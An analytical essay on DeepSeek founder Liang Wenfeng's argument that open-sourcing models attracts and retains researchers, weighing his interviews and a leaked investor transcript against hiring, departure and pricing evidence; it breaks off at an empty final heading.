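# Liang Wenfeng on open-sourcing as a way to attract researchers and build a research culture

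## Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek and the record of what he has said

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models and lets anyone download them. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly what people can do intellectually. Many of its competitors sell access to their models but keep the models private. Liang defends publishing models largely as a way to build a team. He argues that good published work earns respect, that researchers want to work where that happens, and that such a team is worth more to a company than its secrets. Testing that argument requires knowing what he said, when and to whom, and the English versions of his remarks are not always reliable.

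Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and made his money in quantitative trading, where computer models decide what to buy and sell. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, by Yu Lili (于丽丽) (2023), traces how his fund, High-Flyer, moved into AI. The fund, which dates from 2015, set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a first computing cluster with 1,100 graphics processors. By 2021 it had put 1 billion yuan into a second cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which people in the industry considered the minimum needed to train a large model from scratch. In August 2021 the fund's assets passed 100 billion yuan, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025).

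DeepSeek began in 2023 as a separate company, with some staff on loan from High-Flyer. Liang then described the fund as one of DeepSeek's funders and said he was talking to others, though venture capitalists wanted products and an exit sooner than he was willing to promise. Those talks seem to have failed, and High-Flyer funded the company. Liang therefore had no outside investors pressing him to keep DeepSeek's models private until its first outside fundraising, in 2026. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, described him as personally engaged in the company's research.

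### Three records of unequal quality

Liang seldom speaks in public. Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. Most of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from two published interviews and one leaked transcript.

The first interview appeared on 23 May 2023 in Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. DeepSeek had a name and an initial team but had not yet released a model. The interview is mostly about chips, hiring and management, with little about openness. Liang said that DeepSeek could "share most of our training results publicly" and combine this with making money. He expected the big companies to tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be open. He also compared his project to programmers who contribute code to open-source projects after a tiring day at work. These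 remarks are short, but they have some value because Liang made them before DeepSeek's success and so could not have been explaining it in hindsight.

In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their own prices, and the Chinese press called it a price war. V2 used a new method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), which cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of what the common design needs, and DeepSeek had published the method. In Liang's second interview, on 17 July 2024, Yu, who conducted both interviews, asked what would stop everyone else from copying it. Liang's reply is the fullest public statement of his case for openness.

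There is little reason to doubt that Liang said this, but it may not describe DeepSeek accurately. Waves presented him as a technological idealist and quoted unnamed industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers on his "terrifying ability to learn". Yu also asked how a company that avoided publicity could become the first choice for people who build large models. Some of those people would read the answer, so the interview was also a minor form of recruiting, and Liang had good reason to make DeepSeek sound like a good place to do research.

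English readers usually find this interview in *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's annotated translation. Cosmia Nebula has also translated both interviews. The two versions mostly agree, but where Liang talks about attracting people, they differ from each other and from the Chinese text in 暗涌 (Waves). ChinaTalk translates him as saying that contributing to open source "earns us respect". In Chinese he called giving "an extra honour" (额外的荣誉), which Nebula translates as "To give is to receive glory". Liang's next sentence means, roughly, that a company that does this will also have cultural appeal. ChinaTalk's wording, "There is also a cultural attraction for a company to do this", is easily read the opposite way, as saying that open source attracts companies. Nebula adds "to technologists" in square brackets. Liang did not say this, but he probably meant it, since he had just been talking about technical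 people.

Another discrepancy affects the evidence on hiring. Liang said the people behind V2 were new graduates, people a few years out of university, and interns (实习生) in the fourth or fifth year of a doctorate, but both translations leave out "interns".

The third record, a transcript of a closed-door talk of nearly four hours that Liang gave to investors in May 2026, needs more care. The host asked the investors not to pass on figures or share screen recordings, but a transcript spread across Chinese social media in the second half of July. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, carried a full text with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Guiji Guancha Pro (硅基观察Pro), an account on the NetEase platform, published a lightly edited version on 23 July. Sinocism (2026) turned that version into a bilingual text, translated by Anthropic's model Claude and revised by a human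 editor. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), also published on 23 July, brought the main points to a wider audience. Reuters took them from the state-owned outlet Yicai, which took them from a transcript. All these reports seem to go back to a single recording, so their agreement does not corroborate what Liang is reported to have said.

The Chinese text appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software. "Continual learning" (持续学习), which Liang mentioned throughout, is sometimes transcribed as "learning to learn" (学习去学习). "Office" and "MIS" are probably Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. Liang also seems to discuss the price of a "V3.2Flash", a model that does not exist. Somebody has used asterisks to hide the name of a competitor whose open-sourcing Liang called half-hearted. The connection failed while he was explaining when open-sourcing would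 start to hurt DeepSeek's profits. He returned to that point afterwards, but elsewhere sentences break off and their meaning is lost.

The English translation on 36Kr's site adds further errors. It gives the sums of money as ten times too large, perhaps because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million (亿). It also turns a remark about open-sourcing into one about not open-sourcing, so anyone who quotes it on Liang's views risks reporting the opposite of what he said. The Chinese text and the bilingual version are safer to quote.

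DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but some details in it suggest that it is. Liang told the investors that the last release had come at about the end of April and that he expected the next at about the end of June. The release list on DeepSeek's website (DeepSeek, 2026) shows the V4 preview on 24 April and no other release until 13 August. A forger working in July would have known that June had passed without a release, and would have had little reason to include a forecast that had already failed. Liang also said that later versions of V4 would be natively multimodal, meaning able to handle more than text, and DeepSeek released an experimental vision model on 21 August, a month after the leak. This is weaker evidence, since many people could have guessed it.

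It therefore seems reasonable to rely on the transcript for arguments that Liang developed at length and returned to, but much less for a single word or number. For example, in the transcript he put DeepSeek's hardware at about 20,000 chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H series, most of them newly arrived. ChinaTalk had earlier reported a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of that generation. Patel may have guessed too high, Liang may have counted differently, or the software may have transcribed him incorrectly.

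In 2024 Liang was speaking to the public, including possible recruits, and in 2026 to people with money at stake, who needed reassurance that giving models away would not ruin the company. Claims he made to both audiences, such as that the team is what DeepSeek most needs to protect, deserve somewhat more weight.

### What DeepSeek publishes and what it keeps

Liang calls DeepSeek's practice "*open source*" (开源), using the term loosely to mean publishing a model's weights, papers and some code. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Software developers have a stricter standard for open source, which would also require whatever another team needs to rebuild the model. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes the training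 data and code. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through the developer's own app or its API, a paid interface that lets other software use the model while it runs on the developer's machines.

DeepSeek's V4 models are open-weight, and open source only in the loose sense. The April 2026 preview included V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active at any one time, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion with 13 billion active. DeepSeek's announcement linked to the weights of both models and a technical report. According to the model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights, everything in the repository is under the MIT License, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. DeepSeek also supplied inference code, which is used to run a finished model, along with instructions for converting the weights and scripts that show how to format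 messages for the model.

The company did much the same in September with V4.1-Flash, a model with a 552-billion-parameter backbone. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* for the technology outlet VentureBeat, reported that the weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the same licence. The technical report is 51 pages long, according to PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

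DeepSeek keeps back the training data and most of the training code. An outsider can therefore run V4, adapt it and sell products built on it, but cannot retrain it from the same data or check what it learned from. The technical reports partly make up for this by describing methods that a capable laboratory can try to reproduce. Liang told the investors that he wanted competitors to succeed in reproducing them, and that he would explain how if they got stuck. That is generous, if DeepSeek acts on it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to inspect the data.

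DeepSeek is also selective about the evidence it publishes. When it announced V4.1-Flash, it said it would retire V4-Pro, its flagship until then, because tests in several places had shown the newer model ahead on performance, cost, speed and total time. PyTorchKR pointed out that this claim appears in the announcement and the API documentation but not in the technical report, and that DeepSeek did not publish the supporting data.

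Liang said in the transcript that DeepSeek releases the same model that it runs for its own users. He denied saving a better model for paying customers, which a company could do while still meeting the definition of open-weight. The weights do not include the services built around the model, such as web search, file input and speech recognition. DeepSeek made these and other functions of its app available to developers through its API in November 2026.

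### The promise of 2024 and the wording of 2026

In the July 2024 interview, Yu noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started out open and later closed their models, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered, in ChinaTalk's translation. The Chinese (我们不会闭源) is equally direct. He added that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. The word "first" (先) is also in the original, and a suspicious reader could take it to mean that his priorities might one day change, but Liang attached no date or condition to the promise itself.

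In May 2026 Liang was less firm about open-sourcing. In the Chinese text from Gelonghui, he said he thought DeepSeek would continue to open-source its models and that its strongest model would probably be open too (我们最强的模型可能也是会开源的). He said he saw no necessary benefit in closing them, and mentioned that ByteDance had gained no advantage he could see from its closed model.

Much depends here on the word 可能, which can mean anything from "may" to "probably". The Reuters story, as Pakistan's Express Tribune printed it, uses "likely" in the headline and "may" in the line beneath. Liang uses 可能 constantly in the transcript, even about things he plainly believes, so it may be just a habit of speech. But he also made the compatibility of openness and business depend on DeepSeek being content with a limited profit, a condition he had not mentioned when he made the promise in 2024.

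The two statements also cover different things. In 2024 Liang ruled out turning DeepSeek into a closed company, but DeepSeek could technically keep that promise by releasing its second-best models and withholding its best. In 2026 he spoke about the best model, so the later remark is weaker in tone but addresses a point the earlier one left open.

So far DeepSeek's conduct fits the stronger reading. It announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for V4-Pro, its flagship, to V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone could download. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) included the October update of V4.1-Flash in its survey of open models. Liang told the investors that, on an optimistic schedule, DeepSeek could begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters, three times as many as V4-Pro, at the end of 2026. That model would be a harder test,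 because it would cost far more to make than anything the company has given away before.

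## The argument that openness attracts and keeps researchers

When Yu asked in July 2024 what would stop rivals from copying MLA, Liang did not dispute that they could. He replied that DeepSeek's moat, meaning whatever stops competitors from taking away a company's advantage, was its team. Laid out as premises, his answer in ChinaTalk's translation runs roughly as follows:

1. When a technology is disruptive, secrecy protects a lead only for a while. OpenAI kept its models closed and others caught up anyway.
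2. What lasts is the team, meaning the know-how its members build up and an organisation and culture that can keep innovating.
3. Technical people feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work.
4. Giving work away earns a company respect and makes its culture attractive.

If all four claims hold, a company that publishes gives up an advantage it would soon have lost and strengthens its team, which is a lasting one. Liang went further and said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, but the argument requires only that DeepSeek gain more from the people it attracts or keeps than it loses by helping rivals. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Liang offered little evidence on it.

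### How his reasons changed

In 2023 Liang hardly connected openness with recruiting and instead explained it by its benefit to users. He told Yu that he wanted even small apps to be able to use large models cheaply, so that a few people and companies would not monopolise the technology. He came closest to the later argument when he mentioned programmers who contribute code even when they are tired, as an example of something logic cannot explain. When Yu suggested that such work had a spiritual reward, he compared it to a 50-kilometre hike that leaves the body numb and the spirit satisfied.

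By 2024 he was describing that reward as an asset to the company, since it brought respect and made DeepSeek attractive. In the May 2026 transcript he described the company's vision as doing something useful for the world out of great goodwill. He told the investors that this vision requires open source, and that without it he could not organise people at all. He also called open-sourcing a concession to the public that gives staff a sense of achievement and holds them together.

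The claim that openness attracts researchers is separate from the claim that it helps them work together. If openness attracts better people, DeepSeek should have better people than its rivals, but Liang denied in 2026 that it did. He called his staff a more or less random group of ordinary people and credited the company's advantage to how they work together. He may have been modest, but if he was right, openness mainly affects people who have already joined. In his most concrete story about morale, DeepSeek had priced one model high, which displeased the team, and many of them cheered in the company chat when he cut the price to a quarter. The story suggests that staff want people to use their work. Openness helps with that, but a cheap closed model would too.

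### MLA, from one person's idea to a rival's model

MLA is the best-documented case of the process Liang described. As a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In the common design, each of the model's attention heads keeps its own lists, and this store (the KV cache) soon fills the chip's memory as the text gets longer. MLA keeps one much shorter list per token, from which the model can recover what each head needs. According to the abstract of the V2 paper, reprinted in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), V2's cache is 93.3 percent smaller than that of DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, and its maximum output rate is 5.76 times as high. MLA was not the only change between the two models.

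According to Liang, a young researcher thought of designing an alternative after summarising how attention designs were evolving. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea, and the team spent months getting it to work. DeepSeek published the method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), in May 2024. In July 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, released Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters that uses MLA. Moonshot's technical report describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's, but with half as many attention heads to reduce the computation needed for long texts.

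The researcher saw their own idea become central to a well-known model. An AI researcher quoted by Yu thought most companies would have lacked the confidence to approve such an idea. Public credit was more limited, because Liang did not name the person behind the idea and the V2 paper had 156 contributors by Zegart and Johnston's count. People in the field may know whose idea it was, but such a long list makes it hard for anyone else to find out.

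DeepSeek got a cheaper model and praise from people whose opinion researchers care about. According to ChinaTalk's translation, the chief analyst at SemiAnalysis thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied its training setup to his own models. Moonshot got a proven design without going through the failed attempts. It is hard to say how much this hurt DeepSeek, which competes with Moonshot for users and researchers.

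By April 2026 DeepSeek had moved on from MLA. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two newer attention designs that are used together, and at a context length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only a tenth of the cache that V3.2 needed. This fits Liang's claim that a team able to produce the next method matters more than the last method. But MLA is a favorable example for his claim, because people remember it for having worked.

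### What publishing gives away

Yu also suggested to Liang that if technology has no absolute secrets, it can hardly create a lasting gap. Liang answered that "replication requires time and cost". For example, he said, Nvidia's graphics cards hold no secrets in theory, but a competitor would still have to build a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation.

This is in slight tension with the premise about achievement. Staff can enjoy being followed only if others manage to follow, and every detail that helps others shortens DeepSeek's lead. The two ideas are compatible if followers take long enough to catch up. Kimi K2 came fourteen months after the V2 paper, which is a comfortable lead in this industry, but later followers may be faster. In the 2026 transcript, Liang said that the moat around Nvidia's software was disappearing quickly, partly because AI can now write the code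 needed to rebuild it. He was talking about software rather than chips. Building models is also largely software work, so by the same reasoning, DeepSeek's published methods would become quicker to copy.

DeepSeek also keeps some of its knowledge private. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the September model, states that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, involved no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data pipeline. Liang told the investors that data amounts to almost half of a model and that half of his core researchers were labelling it. DeepSeek does not release its data, so some of the protection he credits to the team may come from secrecy.

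A more obvious weakness of the premise about the team is that people can leave and take their know-how with them. A researcher who joins a competitor brings less that is new if DeepSeek has already published the methods, but recruiters can also use the author lists to find people to hire. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), argued that programmers contribute to open projects partly because visible work wins the respect of peers and shows future employers what they can do. This incentive is stronger when the people they want to impress can see the work. That visibility gives researchers a good reason to join an open company, but it also makes it easier for them to get a better offer elsewhere.

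### Whether openness draws people in

Some of the best evidence that researchers value publishing comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to each person. Comparing salaries across scientists would be misleading because the ablest tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. In the working-paper version, firms that let their scientists publish paid on average 25 percent less. The abstract of the journal version also reports a negative relationship but gives no figure. According to both abstracts, the result depends critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

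At a discount of 25 percent, a firm that forbids publishing would have to pay a third more to match the offer. That supports Liang's premise about achievement, and it gives a company that allows publishing a sizeable advantage in hiring new graduates. But Stern studied biologists, and he measured the effect of permission to publish papers, which some companies with closed models also give. The discount is also an average across people who care a great deal about publishing and people who don't care at all.

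There is less evidence from AI laboratories. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. The newspaper's sources said the restrictions had contributed to some departures, and one former researcher considered being unable to publish ruinous for a career. Such departures would be expected if Liang is right, but the evidence for them comes from a few unnamed people. The prominent departures that Fortune (2026) listed a year later fit his argument less well. David Silver left DeepMind to found a company that raised 1.1 billion dollars in its first round, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, which also keeps its best models closed. Fortune did not connect either move with limits on publishing.

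Liang did not mention openness when Yu asked him how DeepSeek could remain the first choice for researchers while avoiding publicity. He answered, "Because we're tackling the hardest problems." He added that China's best people go unrecognised because so little difficult innovation happens there. A defender of the argument could reply that outsiders learn from DeepSeek's papers which problems it is tackling. That is plausible, but the attraction would then be the hard problems, which DeepSeek could also publicise by releasing a strong closed model.

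The timing also fits the argument poorly. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people who were credited on all five of DeepSeek's main papers from January 2024 to February 2025. All 31 had therefore joined by the time the first paper came out, before DeepSeek had much of a reputation for openness. Liang's stated intention to share results may have drawn some of them. But High-Flyer was one of at most five Chinese companies with more than 10,000 graphics processors, according to a Chinese business outlet that Yu cited, and staff could use DeepSeek's training cluster without asking permission. That access to computing power could easily have been reason enough for a young researcher, and DeepSeek's fame was another reason after the success of the R1 model in January 2025.

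DeepSeek's preference for young researchers may have made openness more effective at attracting them, since a graduate with no reputation gains more from a well-known paper than an established scientist does. In 2023 Liang said that his core technical staff were mainly new graduates and people one or two years out of university. He explained that experienced people say at once how something should be done, while beginners try things repeatedly until they find what suits the situation. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese press article, reports that of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of models, more than 70 percent were under 30 and more than 70 percent had no doctorate.

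Zegart and Johnston dispute that the team is inexperienced. They looked up the 223 researchers credited on the five papers in OpenAlex, a research catalogue, and found profiles for 211, with an average of 61 publications each and a median of 24. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. The finding about Chinese careers is believable, but the publication counts look too high for a group this young, and some of the careers look wrong. For example, Zegart and Johnston say Liang moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas Yu described his background as entirely local. The catalogue has probably merged different people who share a name, so its figures are weak evidence against Liang's account of whom he hires.

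A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution extended the study to 356 authors and seven papers. The median number of citations per author had risen from 249 to 681, and Johnston and Zegart attributed this partly to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. The larger pool and the name problem make the exact rise doubtful. Still, it suggests that publishing brings DeepSeek's staff citations that people at a more secretive company would largely miss.

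DeepSeek's hiring has since changed. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Cui Tianyi, formerly of the trading firm Jane Street, had joined to help build the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out tasks. In June the company announced that it wanted to "at least double the size of every department" (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后* (Zimu AI (字母AI), 2026), an article on the Chinese site TMTPost, reported that research posts on Cui's team called for at least two years of research experience and papers at leading conferences. In the same article, graduates who had applied to DeepSeek described more than six rounds of interviews, in which they had to reproduce a paper and answer questions about their experiments until they ran out of answers.

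Cui was writing to strangers on X who had posted about agents, asking whether they would like to apply, and after more than a month he was still short of people. DeepSeek's reputation evidently was not enough to fill these jobs, although strict standards would slow hiring at any company. Openness may also matter less to the engineers, testers and lawyers the company now wants, since few of them build a career on papers. In October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) still described a rapid expansion.

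### Who left, and what kept the others

At least five well-known researchers left DeepSeek before or around its first outside fundraising. The details below come from LabIndex, Feng Yuchen's (冯雨晨, 2026) *DeepSeek无人创业* and Wan Tiannan's (万天南, 2026) *年薪千万不如估值百亿*. The pay figures come from press reports or rumours.

| Researcher | Known at DeepSeek for | Next employer | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|
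| Luo Fuli | V3 | Xiaomi, head of its MiMo models, November 2025 | around 10 million yuan a year |
| Wang Bingxuan | first DeepSeek language model | Tencent, late 2025 | none reported |
| Ruan Chong | models that handle images | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, January 2026 | none reported |
| Guo Daya | R1 | ByteDance, April 2026 | nearly 100 million yuan in total |
| Wei Haoran | DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text in images | unknown; left around February 2026 | none reported |

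DeepSeek marks departed staff in its author lists, which Zimu AI noted is unusual. The V4 list marks ten of nearly 300 people, or about 3 percent. That figure may understate the loss, because it excludes anyone who left too early to be credited and counts all contributors equally. Luo, Wang, Ruan and Guo were among the 31 people who worked on all of the first five papers. Their departures mean DeepSeek has lost at least four of those 31, or about 13 percent of the group that presumably had most of the know-how.

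Competitors lost people too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that nearly 70 technical specialists had left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Seed is a large team, but the article does not give its size, so we can't tell whether the closed company lost a greater share. Alibaba is a more telling comparison. Lin Junyang, who led the development and open-sourcing of its Qwen models, left in March 2026, though people have downloaded the models more than a billion times. Two months later, Wan reported, he was starting a company that investors valued at 2 billion dollars before it had a product or a public name. Openness did not keep him at Alibaba, and the reputation it brought him probably helped him raise the money.

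Most people who have left DeepSeek have gone to other companies or back to universities, and Feng Yuchen found almost none who had founded a start-up. She attributed this partly to the company's flat structure, which produces few well-known managers. Other companies were also making large offers. According to Zimu AI, ByteDance's pay for top new graduates rose from about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 to between 3 and 5 million in 2025, and passed 6 million for some posts in 2026. DeepSeek's salaries are not public, but a package like the one rumoured for Guo would almost certainly exceed his pay there by far more than the third implied by Stern's average.

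In the May 2026 transcript, Liang called the stability of the team DeepSeek's greatest and perhaps only core interest. He said that money and resources were easy to get, and that he would certainly achieve AGI if everyone stayed. He also called losing people the company's biggest risk, but said the fundraising had largely relieved it because staff had received valuable stock options. He thought that if the most important and longest-serving people stayed, the others would too, even with fewer options, because they wanted to work somewhere that could build AGI. He did not mention openness in this passage. He said DeepSeek had always lost fewer people than its peers, but gave no figures.

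The order of events suggests that the options mattered. DeepSeek published its models throughout, so openness cannot explain why departures rose and then apparently fell. Before the fundraising, the company had no outside valuation, and according to LabIndex some staff were asking what their options were worth while competitors prepared to list their shares. By November 2026, after two rounds of investment valued DeepSeek at more than 500 billion yuan, Feng Yuchen wrote that news of departures had become rare. Openness might still explain why few people left at first, if few did, and why people stayed through 2024 with options whose value was unclear, though rivals were also making smaller offers then.

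Some departures may have gone unreported. Liang had also asked for protection that had nothing to do with culture. Ground News (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post story from June, reported that prospective investors had to promise not to poach DeepSeek's staff. Tencent, which had hired Wang months earlier, put 10 billion yuan into the first round. Sinocism does not list ByteDance, where Guo went, among the investors in that round, so ByteDance may be free to keep making offers.

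## Curiosity before revenue, and the commercial case for closed models in China

Stock options have value only if investors expect the company to make money, and Liang has always said that making money comes second. In 2023 Yu told him it was crazy for a commercial company to take on research that could absorb unlimited investment. He replied that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason if he had to, because basic research has a very low return. When she called High-Flyer's 10,000-chip cluster a money burner, he compared it to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

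Liang's position combines a motive, a goal and a prediction about business, and none depends on the others. In 2023 he said his motive was curiosity. He wanted to test the conjecture that human thinking is essentially a language process, which would mean AGI might emerge from language models. He also wanted to understand GPT-4, and understanding it takes many more experiments than copying it. In the May 2026 transcript he spoke much less about curiosity than about goodwill and being useful to people. Those motives differ from curiosity because a curious researcher can be satisfied by a result that helps nobody.

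The goal of AGI has changed least. In 2026 Liang described a route to it that starts with agents, followed by models that keep learning after training, models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. DeepSeek also uses this route to decide what to turn down. Liang called video generation a good business but said the company would not enter it, because it has little to do with how intelligent a model can become.

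Liang predicted that work on AGI would yield things people pay for along the way. He said that a few people were enough to maintain the API, and that DeepSeek had no sales or customer-service staff. He compared the 2025 contest for chatbot users and the 2026 contest for business customers to sesame seeds, and AGI to a watermelon. DeepSeek would take the users and customers within easy reach but would not interrupt its work on AGI to pursue them.

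A curious laboratory could still keep its models closed, but a company that isn't trying to earn as much as possible has less to lose by publishing.

### Working without targets

Liang's account of how he manages people fits this order of priorities. In 2023 he said that High-Flyer had no performance targets, even for its sales staff, and in 2024 that anyone at DeepSeek could use its chips without approval. In 2026 he told the investors that assigned work, such as preparing V4 for release, should ideally take no more than half of a person's time, leaving the rest for whatever that person thought important. Royle (2026) reported these remarks in the Fortune article *Despite China's 996 culture*, along with his statement that DeepSeek's staff generally don't work overtime, but she mistook the investor meeting for a staff meeting.

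He also gave a practical reason for leaving researchers alone. An investor asked how he divided them between catching up with Anthropic's coding models and the unsolved problem of continual learning. Liang answered that continual learning needed ideas and very few chips, so he did not need to divide researchers between the two. DeepSeek calls this kind of research a lucky draw (摸奖) that anyone can enter.

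This is Liang's own account of his company, and by 2026 he had qualified it. He said staff could explore freely if the company had the computing power to support them. He also said some departments now needed a fairly strict hierarchy, because a lot of work could not move forward without such changes. He expected other departments to stay loose and flat.

### The case for keeping models closed

Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, made the best-known Chinese case against open models. In speeches during 2024, he argued that closed models would keep their lead because they have a real business model, and the revenue brings in chips and talented people. He also expected a closed model to cost less to run than an open one of equal ability, since its provider can share the same hardware among many customers. He doubted that outsiders would improve an open model the way programmers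 improve open-source software, because they receive the weights without the training data and their changes rarely become part of the original.

In Li's argument, revenue attracts researchers, which is the reverse of Liang's view. The large packages that ByteDance and Xiaomi reportedly paid to people from DeepSeek give Li's argument some support. The two men agree that a provider operating at scale can run a model more cheaply than a customer who downloads it. From this, Li concluded that customers should buy closed models, while Liang concludes that he can safely give his away.

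Zhu Xiaohu, an investor at GSR Ventures, doubted that building large models was a good business for a start-up. In 2024 he said that he believed in applications that could make money immediately. The case for this is strong when a new model loses its lead within months, since a company with paying customers can switch to a better model. Asked about Zhu, Liang called him logically consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He added, in ChinaTalk's translation, that America's most profitable companies had all built up deep technical foundations first. This reply is weak because it leaves out companies that built such foundations and then failed. Zhu later softened his view, saying early in 2025 that DeepSeek had nearly made him believe in AGI.

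ByteDance probably has the best practical reasons to keep its flagship models closed. It already reaches hundreds of millions of people through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and its chatbot Doubao, so it does not need free downloads to find users. If it published the model behind Doubao, Tencent could offer the same model to its own enormous audience. ByteDance can also afford to lose money for a time. Liang said it was the first to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model in 2024, although he believed the big companies' costs were much higher than his. In 2025 ByteDance published a 36-billion-parameter model but held back its best ones.

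Liang told the investors that people had asked him in 2025 whether Tencent would take DeepSeek's chatbot users by running DeepSeek's open model. He said this had not happened. But DeepSeek was hardly trying to make money from those users and at one point did not want to keep serving them. Releasing a model openly is riskier for a company that depends on its users for income.

### Who opened up

Baidu reversed its position within a year. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 made DeepSeek famous, Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much open-sourcing helps adoption. Baidu released the weights on 30 June, for models of up to 424 billion parameters. The reversal was only partial, since Baidu offered the larger Ernie 5.0, introduced that November, through its own services and not as a download.

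The start-ups Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun went further, publishing large language models in 2025 after keeping their main ones closed in 2024. In *半年融资1500亿元*, an article for the magazine China Entrepreneur, Kong Yuexin (孔月昕, 2026) listed their latest open releases as of October 2026: Moonshot's flagship K3.1 Pro, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash and a preview of StepFun's Step 5. Investors do not seem to mind the open releases. Moonshot's last private round reportedly valued it at about 50 billion dollars, with a Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027, and MiniMax's shares already trade there.

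The companies with the smallest audiences of their own opened their models most fully. For them, a free model is a cheap way to win developers, while ByteDance has less to gain and more to lose. Their change of course therefore supports Liang's view that openness and business are compatible. It is much weaker evidence about curiosity or research culture, because marketing would explain it just as well.

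### The ten-month calculation

In the 2026 transcript, Liang explained how a company can charge for a model that anyone may download. DeepSeek sets its API price so that revenue covers the cost of the equipment in about ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times its cost. Liang called this a sixfold profit, but it is revenue, from which the equipment cost and all other expenses must still be subtracted. Electricity and maintenance would make little difference if his 2023 estimate of about 1 percent of the hardware cost per year still holds.

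Suppose DeepSeek's equipment cost for serving a million tokens is *c*. Its price is then 6*c*, so a competitor running the same weights at *k* times DeepSeek's cost can make money at that price only if *k* is below 6. If DeepSeek charged 100*c*, any competitor with *k* below 100 could make money, and many could undercut DeepSeek. The table shows how long a competitor charging DeepSeek's price would need to recover its equipment cost.

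| Competitor's cost compared with DeepSeek's | Time to recover it at 6*c* | Time to recover it at 100*c* |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 10 months | 18 days |
| 3 times | 30 months | under 2 months |
| 6 times | 60 months, the life of the equipment | under 4 months |
| 20 times | never | 12 months |

Liang gave the example of a competitor with twenty times the costs that could undercut a hundredfold margin. But elsewhere in the meeting, he said that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs were probably "several times" (好几倍) higher than DeepSeek's. If that means three or four times, they could make money at DeepSeek's price, only more slowly. His claim that third parties cannot make a profit holds only if their costs are at least six times as high, and he offered no evidence that they are. That threshold also depends on the chips. Liang said that Huawei's should be written off over three years at most,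 and a ten-month payback returns only 3.6 times the cost in that time.

In 2024 Liang had said that DeepSeek's price left a small margin above cost, but six times the cost of the equipment is much more than that. During the meeting somebody wrote on the screen that a ten-month payback was too profitable. Liang agreed that he could cut prices further, but he thought this would hardly increase use because everyone could already afford the model. By the same reasoning, doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's revenue. If he is right about demand, he is giving up a lot of money in the short term.

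He thinks this restraint benefits a company in the long run. He argued that a company that wants 5 percent of the world's economic output will lose to one that would settle for 1 percent, which will lose to one content with 0.1 percent, and so on until the share is too small to sustain a company. This resembles what economists call limit pricing, in which a seller keeps its price low enough that competitors find it unattractive to enter the market. Liang called restraint a strategy, so his low prices don't prove that he is indifferent to profit.

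### DeepInfer

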